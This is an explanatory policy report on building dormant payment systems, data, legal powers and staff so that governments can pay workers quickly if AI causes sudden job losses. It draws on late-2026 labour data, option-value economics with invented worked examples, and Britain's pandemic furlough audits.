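# Preparing Payment Systems, Statistics and Legal Powers in Advance of AI-Driven Economic Shocks

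## What standby capacity is and why AI raises the question

Standby capacity, also called dormant capacity, is an emergency response system that a government builds and maintains in advance but leaves unused until a decision or a rule activates it. When the emergency is a loss of work, it consists of a payment system, data on people and jobs, legal authority, trained staff and, in many designs, a trigger. A trigger is a rule that switches a programme on or off, usually when a statistic crosses a threshold. Governments keep army reserves for a similar reason, because training soldiers takes too long to begin once an invasion has started.

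Standby capacity has entered discussions of employment because many economists now think AI could cause a large loss of work, though its date, size and form remain unknown. In July 2026 a group of economists and technology leaders warned governments to prepare for the economic effects of AI, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring 'Large-Scale Job Displacement'*. *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes the risk of misallocating money by overreacting and of leaving workers without support by preparing too little. Standby capacity lets a government prepare despite this uncertainty. The government pays each year to keep the machinery able to work, and can then act later without having committed itself to act. Economists call the value of that freedom option value.

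### The parts and what they are not

The payment system is the software and banking links that send money to the accounts of people on a list. Data on people and jobs are records that connect a person to an employer, a wage and a bank account, and are recent enough to act on. Legal authority must cover both the spending and the use of those records, because a tax office that holds every worker's pay records may have no right to share them with a benefits agency. A legislature can grant this authority in advance as a standby power, usable only when a stated condition holds or an official declares it. Staff need to know the system well enough to run it under pressure, which in practice means having run it before.

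If one of these is missing, the others cannot be used until it is in place. All of them also decay as people change banks, experienced staff retire and software suppliers drop old versions. Even well-maintained capacity may not suit the emergency that occurs. Fit is the chance that capacity prepared for one kind of shock will be usable for the shock that occurs. A furlough scheme, which pays part of the wages of employees whom firms keep on without work, fits a temporary shutdown well but does little for people whose employer does not intend to take them back.

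A permanent benefit is not standby capacity, because it pays out all the time. Unemployment insurance (UI), which the American states run under federal rules, pays people who lose their jobs, and short-time work schemes such as Germany's Kurzarbeit top up the pay of workers whose employers cut their hours. Both are always open. Either programme can still include some standby capacity, such as a dormant rule that lengthens benefits in a slump, and running the programme every day keeps that capacity in working order at little extra cost.

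A cash reserve is not standby capacity either. It solves a financing problem, but financing rarely delays the first payment for a government that can borrow within days, and a reserve does not provide recipients' bank details. A written plan is the easiest thing to mistake for standby capacity, because it can name the agency, the amount and the formula while leaving all the building for later. A practical way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the agency could send a correct payment to a thousand test recipients this month without new software, new staff or a new law.

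### The delivery chain for one worker

Any payment passes through a delivery chain: identify people, establish eligibility, calculate the amount, pay, check, and correct errors. Under ordinary unemployment insurance (UI), for example, a laid-off customer-service worker in Ohio starts the chain herself by filing a claim. The state agency confirms her identity, looks up her past earnings in employers' quarterly reports, and asks her employer why she left, because people who resign without good cause generally do not qualify. It then calculates a weekly benefit, a fraction of her past pay up to a cap, and sends it to her bank account or a debit card. She regularly confirms that she is still out of work, and the agency checks her name against records of new hires. If a wage report is missing or the employer disputes her account of why she left, a caseworker has to reopen the file. Failures at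 any step produce improper payments, which go to the wrong person or in the wrong amount because of fraud or error.

Much of this work can come before the shock.

| Step | Possible before the shock | Left until she loses the job |
|---|---|---|
| Identify people | A register of verified identities, addresses and bank accounts | Finding people whom the register misses |
| Establish eligibility | Written rules, earnings histories, a channel through which employers report departures | The fact that her job has ended |
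| Calculate the amount | A tested formula, run on existing wage records | Earnings since the last wage report |
| Pay | Bank links, trial payments, room for a surge in volume | Sending the money |
| Check | Automatic matches against deaths, new hires and duplicate claims | Investigating the cases that the matches flag |
| Correct errors | Appeal rules, repayment terms, trained caseworkers | The individual disputes |

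The only new fact the agency needs is that she stopped working that Friday. How soon it learns the rest depends on choices made years earlier. If employers report wages quarterly, the agency's newest figure may be several months old. A register that employers update with every payroll run would cut that to weeks.

Programme rules can add steps to the chain or remove them. A flat payment to everyone on the register skips eligibility and calculation almost entirely, but it also goes to many people who have lost nothing. A benefit reserved for people harmed by AI adds the step of proving that AI caused the harm. GovAI doubts whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and a caseworker handling a disputed claim while others wait is in a worse position to do so than a researcher.

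### Seeing, deciding, delivering

A government needs time to detect a problem, decide on a response and deliver it. Different parts of standby capacity shorten each delay.

Detecting a shock depends on data. Statistical agencies publish official job counts monthly and then revise them. When the US Bureau of Labor Statistics released its November 2026 figures, it also took 78,000 jobs off its earlier estimates for September and October. Payroll records can give more detail, by age and occupation, but someone has to arrange access to them and analyse them.

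If no law already authorizes emergency payments, a legislature must agree on who gets money, how much and for how long, while losses mount. With a standby power in place, the government only has to make a declaration, and an automatic trigger can remove even that decision.

Delivery depends on the payment system, the register and the staff. Activation time is the time from the decision to act until the first correct payments. Payments must be correct to count, because an agency can always pay sooner by checking less.

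Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a government takes four months to detect a wave of layoffs, two to pass a law and three to pay people. A flawless payment system would cut the total from nine months to about six. A standby power triggered by a statistic would save the two months of debate but none of the four months of detection, because the trigger cannot fire until the statistic shows the layoffs. It will not fire at all if the statistic fails to move, which is a real possibility in the American figures of late 2026.

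### AI and jobs in late 2026

The US unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026, even though employers shed 6,000 jobs and forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes the fall to people leaving the labour market, as the workforce shrank by 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year. The number of jobs the economy must add each month to keep unemployment flat, known as the breakeven rate, has also dropped. According to Dallas Fed research cited in *‘Welcome to the new zero’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), it went from a peak of about 250,000 in 2023 to about minus 3,000 in late 2025, largely because of lower immigration. Little of this has to do with AI, but it means that jobs can disappear without a rise in the unemployment rate, the best-known measure of distress. People already out of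 work are finding it hard to return, and 28% of them have been unemployed for 27 weeks or more, the highest share outside a recession since 1950.

The most quoted evidence on AI itself is the count of layoffs that companies blame on it. Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs put the total at 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that the count includes only announced cuts that a company attributed to AI, so it omits hiring freezes and teams that shrink by attrition. In June, the bank used modelling to estimate a net drag of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries.

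The count is also erratic. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 AI-attributed cuts in May, a record, and 1,265 in October. In November the number jumped to 20,992, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the firm's figures. That was 28% of all cuts announced in the month, and consumer-goods makers and insurers were now citing AI as well as technology companies, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Yet announced cuts from all causes came to 692,510 in the first eleven months of 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025, by the firm's own account in Blumenfeld (2026), *Challenger Report*. Because the AI count can fall by 97% between May and October and then rise sixteenfold in a month, it reflects what companies choose to announce at least as much as what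 happens to work, and would make a poor basis for payments.

Hiring gives a steadier signal. Using ADP payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found a 16% relative decline in the employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The August 2026 revision, with data through June, puts the gap at 19%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the difference comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, with little change in how many they let go. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* finds no economy-wide displacement and does not claim that AI caused the pattern. The pattern weakens after controlling for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI.

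*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) did not find the same trouble in the government's household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 did not rise significantly relative to earlier summers, or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. The two results are compatible, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and takes one in a restaurant widens the gap in the payroll study but counts as employed in the survey. Reduced hiring also matters for the delivery chain, since a person no firm hired has no lost job to report and few past earnings from which to calculate a benefit.

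Forecasts of AI's economic effects vary far more than the present evidence does. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 leading economists, among other groups, for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. On average, the economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI outperforms all humans at many tasks. In that scenario, their median forecast is that labour force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030. The 10th to 90th percentile range is 54.7% to 62.3%, according to figures reproduced in HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. At the institute's conversion rate of 2.76 million people per percentage point, the two ends are some 21 million people apart, though both assume the same very capable AI. The working paper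 version of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) attributes most of the experts' disagreement to what such systems would do to the economy, and less of it to how soon they will arrive.

Models made for the purpose show a similar spread. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, describes three paths to 2030. In the mildest, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the most extreme, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The scenarios illustrate what follows from given assumptions, and the paper's summary gives no probabilities for them. For a planner, they show the range a system might have to cover, from a negligible rise in claims to more claims than any benefits agency has the staff to process.

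### Four dimensions of an AI shock

Most experience with emergency payments comes from the 2020 pandemic, when work stopped within weeks across many industries and governments expected most of it to return. An AI shock could differ in its speed, its breadth and whether the lost work is expected to return.

AI-driven change has been gradual so far, but it may not stay that way. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an October note in which Goldman's Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers over the transition and finds that past automation did most of its damage in recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs held steady in expansions and dropped during the downturns of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. If the pattern repeats, years of little displacement could end with heavy job losses within a few quarters, during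 a recession that is already increasing unemployment claims. A slow shock would leave time to pass laws and build systems, which weakens the case for paying to maintain standby capacity now. The historical pattern restores some of that case, although it is based on a handful of recessions and on technologies that automated clerical and factory work.

The right form of support depends on whether job losses are temporary or lasting. In Briggs's data, the share of routine jobs did not recover after the recessions. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman's later work on displaced workers also points to lasting losses, heaviest for those aged 35 and over. Furlough schemes spend money to keep workers attached to their firms, which makes less sense when the loss is lasting. Lasting losses call for income support during a longer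 job search, and perhaps for retraining, and someone would have to justify when a programme meant to last months should end.

Goldman judged in August 2026 that AI's effects on employment were "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", but by late October a memo from the bank described them as spreading into finance, telecoms and administrative services (Wilkins 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). A concentrated shock suggests a targeted programme, which needs a list of occupations to cover. That list usually comes from exposure scores, which give the percentage of an occupation's tasks that an AI language model can help with. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, warn against relying on these scores, because average exposure differed 3.6-fold when other researchers repeated the best-known scoring exercise with three newer models.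 Lund and colleagues want policymakers to aim for preparedness rather than prediction. That favours a register of all workers over one limited to those who look vulnerable this year.

AI could harm workers with or without raising unemployment. People who lose their jobs and stop looking for work aren't counted as unemployed, nor are graduates who settle for worse jobs. AI can also slow pay growth without reducing employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found real wage growth 6.7% lower after 2023 in the occupations where people use AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. Because it compared whole occupations, it could have missed losses confined to the youngest workers. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, economists put unemployment at only 6%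 even in the rapid scenario, below its level after the 2008 financial crisis, but expected millions to leave the labour force. UI would reach few of those people because it replaces the wages of workers who have lost a job and are looking for another. It also doesn't compensate for smaller pay rises.

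## How to value capacity that may never be used

A government that builds standby capacity hopes never to use it, which makes the usual test of public spending awkward to apply. Most of the money is sunk, meaning that the government cannot recover it if the emergency never comes, and this is a reason to wait. But the system takes months or years to build, so a government that waits until the emergency is evident may have no way of paying people at that point, which is a reason to start beforehand. Economists have studied both problems in settings as varied as wilderness, power stations and tax offices.

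### The case for waiting

The formal argument for waiting began with work on land development. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines irreversible developments whose future benefits are uncertain. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in papers including *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduces the problem to two periods. In each period an agency either preserves a tract of land or develops it, and development is permanent. The agency does not know today what the land will be worth in the second period, but it will find out when that period begins. Write B₂(0) for the second-period benefit if the land is still wild, B₂(1) for the benefit if it is developed, and E for an average over the possible outcomes.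 An analyst who ignores the coming news averages each benefit and takes the larger. An agency that has kept the land wild can look first and choose afterwards. The difference between the two is the option value:

option value = E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}] − max{E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]}

In an invented example, development is equally likely to be worth $10m more than preservation or $6m less. On average it is worth $2m more, so an agency deciding now would develop. An agency that waits to find out would develop only in the good case, and would gain $5m on average (half of $10m, plus half of nothing). The option value of waiting is the $3m difference. It can never be negative, because choosing after finding out is never worse on average than choosing before. The OECD calls it quasi-option value in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis.

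Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the corresponding argument for business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Pindyck had illustrated it in a 1990 survey, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with even odds. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now yields an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year, and building only if the price rises, raises the expected profit to $386. The firm should build at once only if the factory costs less than $642. Below that cost, the income lost by waiting a year outweighs the protection against a fall in price.

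Fisher shows that option value is the same quantity in the land and factory problems. Both imply that a project should do more than cover its costs. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, stated that an investor should go ahead only when waiting costs more than the information gained is worth.

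Standby capacity meets the conditions of this theory only in part. Pindyck's example of a sunk cost is a steel plant, which can make nothing but steel. Software written to pay one category of displaced worker at one replacement rate is similarly limited, but a tax office can use a verified list of names and bank accounts every day. A late payment can also do permanent harm if a family loses its home before the money arrives, and the OECD guidance allows for irreversible benefits as well as irreversible costs. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, the case for holding back applies widely but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

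Waiting is also valuable only if the government learns something from it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whatever the agency did. Some of what a benefits ministry needs to know will arrive that way, such as whether AI destroys jobs suddenly or slowly, and in which occupations. It can learn other things only by building the payment system. For example, it may find that a tenth of its bank details are out of date only when it tries to pay people.

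Pindyck shows that research can be worth buying even when the investment it informs would lose money on average. Suppose a firm can build a $1,200 widget factory only this year, and building it would lose $100 on average. If $50 of market research would reveal next year's price, the firm should buy the research, because building only if the price makes the factory profitable earns $150 on average after paying for it. By the same reasoning, a trial payment run can be worth its cost even when the full system is not.

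### The case for starting early

The widget factory can be built instantly, so the firm loses only one year's income by waiting for news. Pindyck notes that irreversibility matters less when waiting is more costly or there is less time to wait. If the firm had to build today or never, it should build today.

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) estimate in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* that the world could install capacity for only about 4.5 billion courses of vaccine a year once a pandemic had begun, however much it spent, because factories take months to set up and inputs run short. Vaccinating 70% of humanity within six months would need capacity for 15.7 billion a year. They propose spending $60bn in advance and $5bn a year afterwards, and estimate a net gain of more than $500bn over a vigorous emergency programme that starts late. The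 same comparison is relevant to payment systems, because the alternative to standby capacity is usually an improvised scheme that does eventually pay people.

Theorists disagree about whether slow building favours an early start. Majd and Pindyck, in a 1987 model that Pindyck's survey describes, found that the longer a project takes, the more valuable it has to look before a firm should begin, partly because more can change before completion. Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, modelled something closer to an emergency service: a supplier, such as an electric utility, that has to meet unpredictable demand and pays a penalty for unmet demand and a cost for idle capacity. With a one-year building time, greater uncertainty made the utility postpone expansion. With eight years, the effect shrank sharply, and for plausible values it reversed, so that the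 utility built slightly sooner and on a smaller scale. *Time-to-build and the inverse U-shape investment-uncertainty relationship* reports a similar pattern in a different model, where uncertainty encourages investment only if the lag is long enough.

The difference comes from what the builder loses by being late. Majd and Pindyck's firm receives a finished project at whatever value it then has, and no customers go unserved in the meantime. The utility leaves customers unserved in months when it lacks capacity. Emergency payments are like the utility's supply, because a system finished after the wave of layoffs cannot provide the money people needed during it.

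*The Origins of State Capacity* (Besley and Persson 2009) treats a state's ability to tax and its ability to enforce contracts as "ex ante investments under uncertainty". A government pays for both in one period and can use them only in the next, when it learns how badly the public needs collective spending. War is the paper's leading example of such a need. Britain first introduced an income tax under the financial pressure of the Napoleonic wars, and the United States did so during its civil war. Governments in the model cannot wait and build later, because the capacity would come too late to meet the need. A greater expected need therefore always increases investment today.

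Two other results from Besley and Persson apply to standby capacity. The ability to tax and the ability to enforce contracts are usually complements, each raising the return on the other. Similarly, a payment system and the legal authority to use it are worth little without each other. Governments also build less capacity when public money is already scarce, which suggests that preparing is cheapest in calm times, when the danger is hardest to see. Besley and Persson's model assumes that capacity does not depreciate, so it leaves out the cost of upkeep, which matters a great deal here.

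### A formula for the yearly value

Option value and the cost of delay can share one calculation if the government works out what the capacity is worth in an average year:

yearly value = p × f × (m × h + e) − (b + u)

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that a shock arrives in a given year | To be found |
| f | Fit: the chance that the capacity is usable for the shock that arrives | 0.5 |
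| m | Months saved compared with an improvised response | 3 |
| h | Harm caused by each month of delay | $2bn |
| e | Improper payments avoided | $3bn |
| b | Yearly share of the build cost | $100m |
| u | Yearly upkeep cost | $150m |

The figures in the right-hand column are invented and describe a country that would owe displaced workers $10bn a month. The system costs $1bn to build, spread over a ten-year life. The harm is what people lose because the money is late, not counting the money itself, and is set at a fifth of the sum due. Avoiding $3bn of improper payments would mean an error rate five percentage points lower over a six-month programme.

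If the capacity is usable when a shock comes, it saves three months, worth $2bn each, and $3bn of improper payments, for a total of $9bn. It is unusable half the time, so the expected benefit per shock is $4.5bn. The country pays $250m a year for the capacity, whether or not a shock comes. Dividing $250m by $4.5bn gives a break-even probability of about 5.6% a year, or one shock every 18 years. If the annual probability is 5%, the capacity loses an average of $25m a year, and if it is 10%, the capacity gains an average of $200m.

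| Change to the example | Expected benefit when a shock comes | Break-even yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.5bn | 5.6% |
| Fit of 0.8 | $7.2bn | 3.5% |
| One month saved, fit of 0.5 | $2.5bn | 10% |
| Fit of 0.1 | $0.9bn | 28% |

The $100m yearly share of the build cost leaves out interest. At the 4% rate that Glennerster and colleagues use, the share would be about $123m, and the break-even would rise to about 6.1%. Upkeep matters more because it is the larger part of the yearly cost in the example and, unlike the build cost, can be stopped if the government loses confidence in the project. That makes the decision easier to reverse than building a factory, although the capacity decays once the payments stop.

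### When early building is not worth it

The months saved depend on how long a scheme takes to build and how much warning the government has. Suppose that a hurried build takes seven months and the government starts it four months before people need the money. The improvised scheme is three months late, while a standby system that the government can activate within those four months pays on time, so m is 3. With eight months' warning, the improvised scheme is ready too, so the standby system saves no time. It probably saves little in improper payments either, because the build was not rushed. The government has then paid for years of upkeep with little or no benefit.

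Short build times weaken the case for building in advance in the same way. Britain set up its furlough scheme in about four weeks in 2020, and a country confident of repeating that would save at most a month by building early. The probability of a shock would then have to reach 10% a year to justify doing so (third row of the table).

Warning time should be measured from when the government would start work. That may be long after the first worrying statistic, because ministers rarely spend money on a forecast that many of their advisers dispute. A slow decline in hiring might still leave a year or more to prepare. If AI job losses instead come in a sudden recession, as those from past automation tended to, there could be too little time to build any of the capacity.

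Low fit weakens the case for investing more than a modest shortfall in speed does. At a fit of 0.1, the investment would be worthwhile only if shocks came more often than once every four years. Fit may improve as the form of the shock becomes clearer, so waiting can have value. Suppose the yearly probability of a shock is 8% and two years of observation would let designers raise fit from 0.5 to 0.8. Waiting gives up $110m a year of net value, or $220m in total. The better system is then worth $216m a year more than the hasty one, so the country recovers its loss in about a year. If the two years reveal nothing, the $220m is lost. The comparison also assumes that nobody could adapt the hasty system cheaply, which is truer of some parts than others.

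### Which shocks to count, and which parts to build

The probability in the formula should cover every shock in which the capacity could be used, not only AI shocks. A payment system proposed because of AI could use the same register and bank links to pay people in a pandemic or a deep recession. The formula then becomes a sum, with a separate probability, fit and benefit for each kind of shock.

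| Shock | Yearly probability | Fit | Benefit if the capacity works | Expected yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven loss of work | 3% | 0.5 | $9bn | $135m |
| Pandemic | 1% | 0.8 | $9bn | $72m |
| Deep recession | 5% | 0.5 | $5bn | $125m |

Only the pandemic probability comes from evidence. Glennerster and colleagues estimate about a 1% chance each year of a pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19. The example assumes one month saved in a recession instead of three, because unemployment insurance already reaches many of the people who lose their jobs. None of the three shocks would justify the $250m yearly cost by itself, but their combined expected benefit is $332m. This total assumes that the shocks happen separately. An AI shock during a recession should count once, so a government that expects the two to coincide would need to reduce the total.

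It also helps to value the parts of the system separately. Identity records, bank details and payroll data are useful in almost any emergency, while rules and software for a specific benefit are useful only if that benefit suits the shock. Suppose the shared parts cost $150m a year, save two of the three months and avoid $2bn of improper payments, with a fit of 0.6. They are worth $3.6bn when a shock comes and break even at a shock probability of about 4.2%. The benefit-specific parts cost the other $100m, save one month and avoid $1bn of improper payments, with a fit of only 0.3. They are worth $0.9bn and break even at about 11%. Together, the two sets of parts make up the original example, which breaks even at 5.6%. If the true probability is 7%, the whole package passes the test, but the country would do better to build only the shared parts.

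Building the shared parts first and designing the benefit later is the most practical way to reconcile the two bodies of theory. Better information about the shock would do little to improve the shared parts, so the argument for starting early applies to them. The design of the benefit can wait because it depends heavily on that information. Pindyck describes staged investments of this kind as compound options, in which finishing each stage gives the investor the right to begin the next. For example, an oil company that acquires reserves gains the right, but not the obligation, to drill wells later.

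Shared capacity is also easier to keep in working order. During Covid-19, some of the reserve vaccine capacity that governments had contracted for failed because of cross-contamination at the manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions. Glennerster and colleagues recommend allowing and even encouraging reserve factories to make other vaccines in ordinary times, because regular production shows whether a factory works. Using a bank-details register to pay tax refunds every spring tests it in the same way and covers part of its cost.

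Flexibility has drawbacks, though. In a model by He and Pindyck, described in Pindyck's survey, equipment that can make either of two products costs more than equipment for one, and the firm has to judge whether the flexibility is worth the extra money. A register of everyone's employer, wage and bank account is harder to secure and to get through a legislature than a short list for one programme, and if it fails, every programme that relies on it fails at once. Glennerster and colleagues address a similar worry about vaccines by spreading investment across several production technologies, since nobody can know which will work against the next virus. A modest version for payments is a second way to reach recipients who are missing from the main register.

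### Where the formula is weakest

Nobody knows p for an AI shock. Glennerster and colleagues had records of 476 epidemics since 1600, and they still tested how expected losses would change if their arrival rate were wrong. Halving the rate cut expected losses from $712bn a year to $356bn, and doubling it raised them to $1,165bn. No comparable record exists for sudden, AI-driven losses of work, so the nearest substitute is expert opinion. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, economists gave a 14% chance to very rapid AI progress by 2030, which is about 3% a year if spread evenly over five years. Rapid progress need not mean a sudden loss of jobs. At about 3% a year, an AI shock alone would fail the test in the worked example.

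Uncertainty about the probability p matters less than it may seem. The yearly value rises linearly with p, so a government that finds 2% and 12% equally believable can use 7%, provided that it cares only about the average result. A cautious government may care more about the worst case, and its choice then depends on which outcome it considers worst. *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty* (Delaney, 2022) models an investor who does not know the odds and plans for the least favourable ones. Unknown odds alone make her invest sooner, because they reduce the value of holding on to the opportunity. A delay between paying and receiving also makes her invest sooner if she expects the payoff to grow meanwhile. When she faces both, and either the uncertainty or the delay is large enough, she invests later than she would under the standard rule, because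 she plans for a disappointing payoff throughout the delay.

Her worst case is that the project earns little. For a government, the equivalent is building the system and then seeing no shock, and a finance ministry may well see it that way. But if the government judges outcomes by its citizens' welfare, the worst case is a shock, with or without a system to meet it. Planning for the worst then means using the highest believable probability of a shock in the formula instead of the lowest. The same caution can therefore support either decision, and an official who invokes it ought to say which loss the government is guarding against.

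Harm is just as hard to value. The JPMorgan Chase Institute's *Consumption Effects of Unemployment Insurance during the Covid-19 Pandemic* found that spending fell by 20% among unemployed people whose benefits were substantially delayed. That does not support the $2bn in the example, which is also a fifth of the payments due, because households eventually receive their arrears and so lose less welfare than the drop in spending suggests. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption about how much less an extra dollar means to people who already have more, a household that spends a fifth less for a month and catches up later loses the equivalent of about 2% of a month's spending. Assuming a stronger aversion to hardship raises that to about 5%.

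If the benefit roughly equals a month's spending, the harm from $10bn of late payments would be $0.2bn to $0.5bn a month. At $0.5bn, the break-even probability doubles to about 11%. The typical claimant would have to halve her spending for the harm to reach $2bn on the logarithmic assumption. The mean fall in spending of 20% understates the total harm, because some claimants lose much more than the average and harm grows faster than the shortfall. Evictions, lasting debts and lost sales at local shops would raise it further. Even so, the invented $2bn figure is at the generous end, and anyone who uses the formula for a real budget should show the result at a quarter of it.

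The value of avoided improper payments can also be too high because some of these payments cost society much less than they cost the treasury. Money that goes to an organised fraud ring abroad is lost to the country, but an overpayment to a worker who has lost her job is a transfer to someone who may need it. If only half of the $3bn is a true loss, the break-even rises from 5.6% to about 6.7%.

Finally, readiness changes behaviour, which the formula treats as fixed. An employer who knows that laid-off staff will be paid within days has less reason to keep them through a bad quarter. Households may save less, and state agencies may neglect their own systems if they expect to rely on a national one. Glennerster and colleagues describe a related problem between countries. A country that prepares its own vaccine capacity competes less for scarce supplies in a pandemic. This benefits its neighbours,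 so each country is tempted to leave the spending to the others.

Governments may also use the system simply because it exists. If ministers switched it on for a month without good reason once in ten years, and a fifth of the $10bn they paid out was wasted, the average yearly cost would rise by $200m and the break-even would rise from 5.6% to 10%. Besley and Persson describe a similar political fear, in which a group in power may decline to build fiscal capacity that its opponents could later use to redistribute money away from it. Political stability makes such investment more likely. A standby power that strictly limits who can be paid, and for how long, might therefore make it easier to agree on building the system.

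One benefit of readiness is that people who trust that help would come may cut their spending less when they first hear rumours of layoffs. An older meaning of option value, separate from Arrow and Fisher's, is what people would pay for access to something they may never need. Weisbrod (1964) argued in *Collective-Consumption Services of Individual-Consumption Goods* that subsidising a service can sometimes serve the public when private firms cannot provide it profitably, and *Resource Allocation with Probabilistic Individual Preferences* examines goods that people must decide on before knowing whether they will want them. But Fisher cautions that this kind of option value depends on people's aversion to risk and can be positive or negative. It is safer to leave it out of the valuation than to use it to justify a project that could not be justified otherwise.

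## Audits of pandemic wage support in Britain, New Zealand and Germany

Standby capacity is most valuable when it saves months and prevents improper payments, and the spring of 2020 provided some evidence on both. Within a few weeks, governments in most rich countries had to start supporting the wages of people the pandemic had left idle. Britain had no existing wage support scheme, New Zealand had run small ones after two earthquakes, and Germany had a permanent one in law.

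### How Britain's furlough scheme worked

The British government announced the Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme, usually called furlough, on 20 March 2020, three days before the first national lockdown. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, ran the scheme. Employers could put staff on leave and claim a grant for 80% of their usual pay, up to £2,500 a month per person. Claims opened on 20 April and could cover wages back to 1 March. By the time the scheme closed in September 2021, 1.3 million employers had claimed about £70bn for 11.7 million jobs, according to HM Treasury and HMRC's *The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme final evaluation* (2023).

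HMRC could identify workers because employers already sent it a payroll report every time they paid staff, through a system called Real Time Information. An employee originally qualified only if her employer had included her in a report by 19 March, the day before the announcement. This rule stopped fraudsters from inventing staff after hearing about the grants. The employer then chose whom to furlough, told them, and worked out the amount with an online calculator. Until July 2020 furloughed staff could do no work for the firm. Employers did not have to show they had lost revenue.

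HMRC allowed itself up to 72 hours to screen each claim for fraud, and the bank transfer took up to three more days. The employer then had to pass the money to the worker. HMRC paid 99.5% of claims within six working days, so the first employers received their grants before the end of April, making the activation time a little over five weeks.

HMRC's technical staff built the claims service in four weeks, according to *Implementing employment support schemes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. HMRC's major IT projects usually take about 18 months, and even small ones take at least eight. The auditors found that contingency planning for a pandemic had covered public health but not the economy, and that officials had no existing employment scheme they could easily adapt. The Treasury instead drew on its plans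 for financial rescues, some draft policy work on wage subsidies, and advice from German officials on short-time work.

Britain did, however, already have the payroll reports, a contract with a software supplier that HMRC could use at once, and managers who had recently worked on emergency planning for Brexit. In terms of the earlier worked example, it had most of the shared parts of standby capacity but none of the benefit-specific ones.

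The hurry caused problems inside HMRC. Front-line staff sometimes received new guidance with little notice and applied it inconsistently, and some failed to take callers through the security questions. HMRC had planned for junior staff to handle simple cases and pass on the difficult ones, but had not made clear who was responsible for what. At one point staff were passing 80% of calls about the scheme for the self-employed to more senior colleagues. HMRC concluded that it should have involved its front-line teams earlier. A rehearsal would probably have exposed the same fault.

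### Who Britain left out, and why

The government announced the second scheme, for self-employed people, on 26 March and opened it on 13 May, two weeks ahead of schedule. The first grant covered 80% of three months' average trading profit, up to £7,500. HMRC had no monthly data on these people, so it used their annual tax returns, invited those who appeared to qualify, and calculated the grants itself.

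Together, the two schemes excluded as many as 2.9 million people. The National Audit Office distinguished the groups that ministers had chosen to exclude from those that HMRC could not verify.

| Excluded group | Estimated number | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, with less than half their income from trading | 1.4 million | Policy |
| Self-employed, with no profit or a loss | 0.5 million | Policy |
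| Self-employed, with profits above £50,000 | 0.2 million | Policy |
| Company directors who paid themselves in dividends | 0.7 million | Tax returns do not separate these dividends from investment income |
| Short-term contractors and freelancers missing from a payroll | 0.4 million | No payroll record at the cut-off date |
| People newly self-employed in 2019–20 | 0.2 million | No tax return yet |

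The policy groups overlap and together contain 1.6 million people. The other 1.3 million lost out because of gaps in the data. These figures are rough. Most of the estimates in the lower half of the table come from outside bodies, including a campaign group for excluded workers, and some people in every row could keep working and needed no help.

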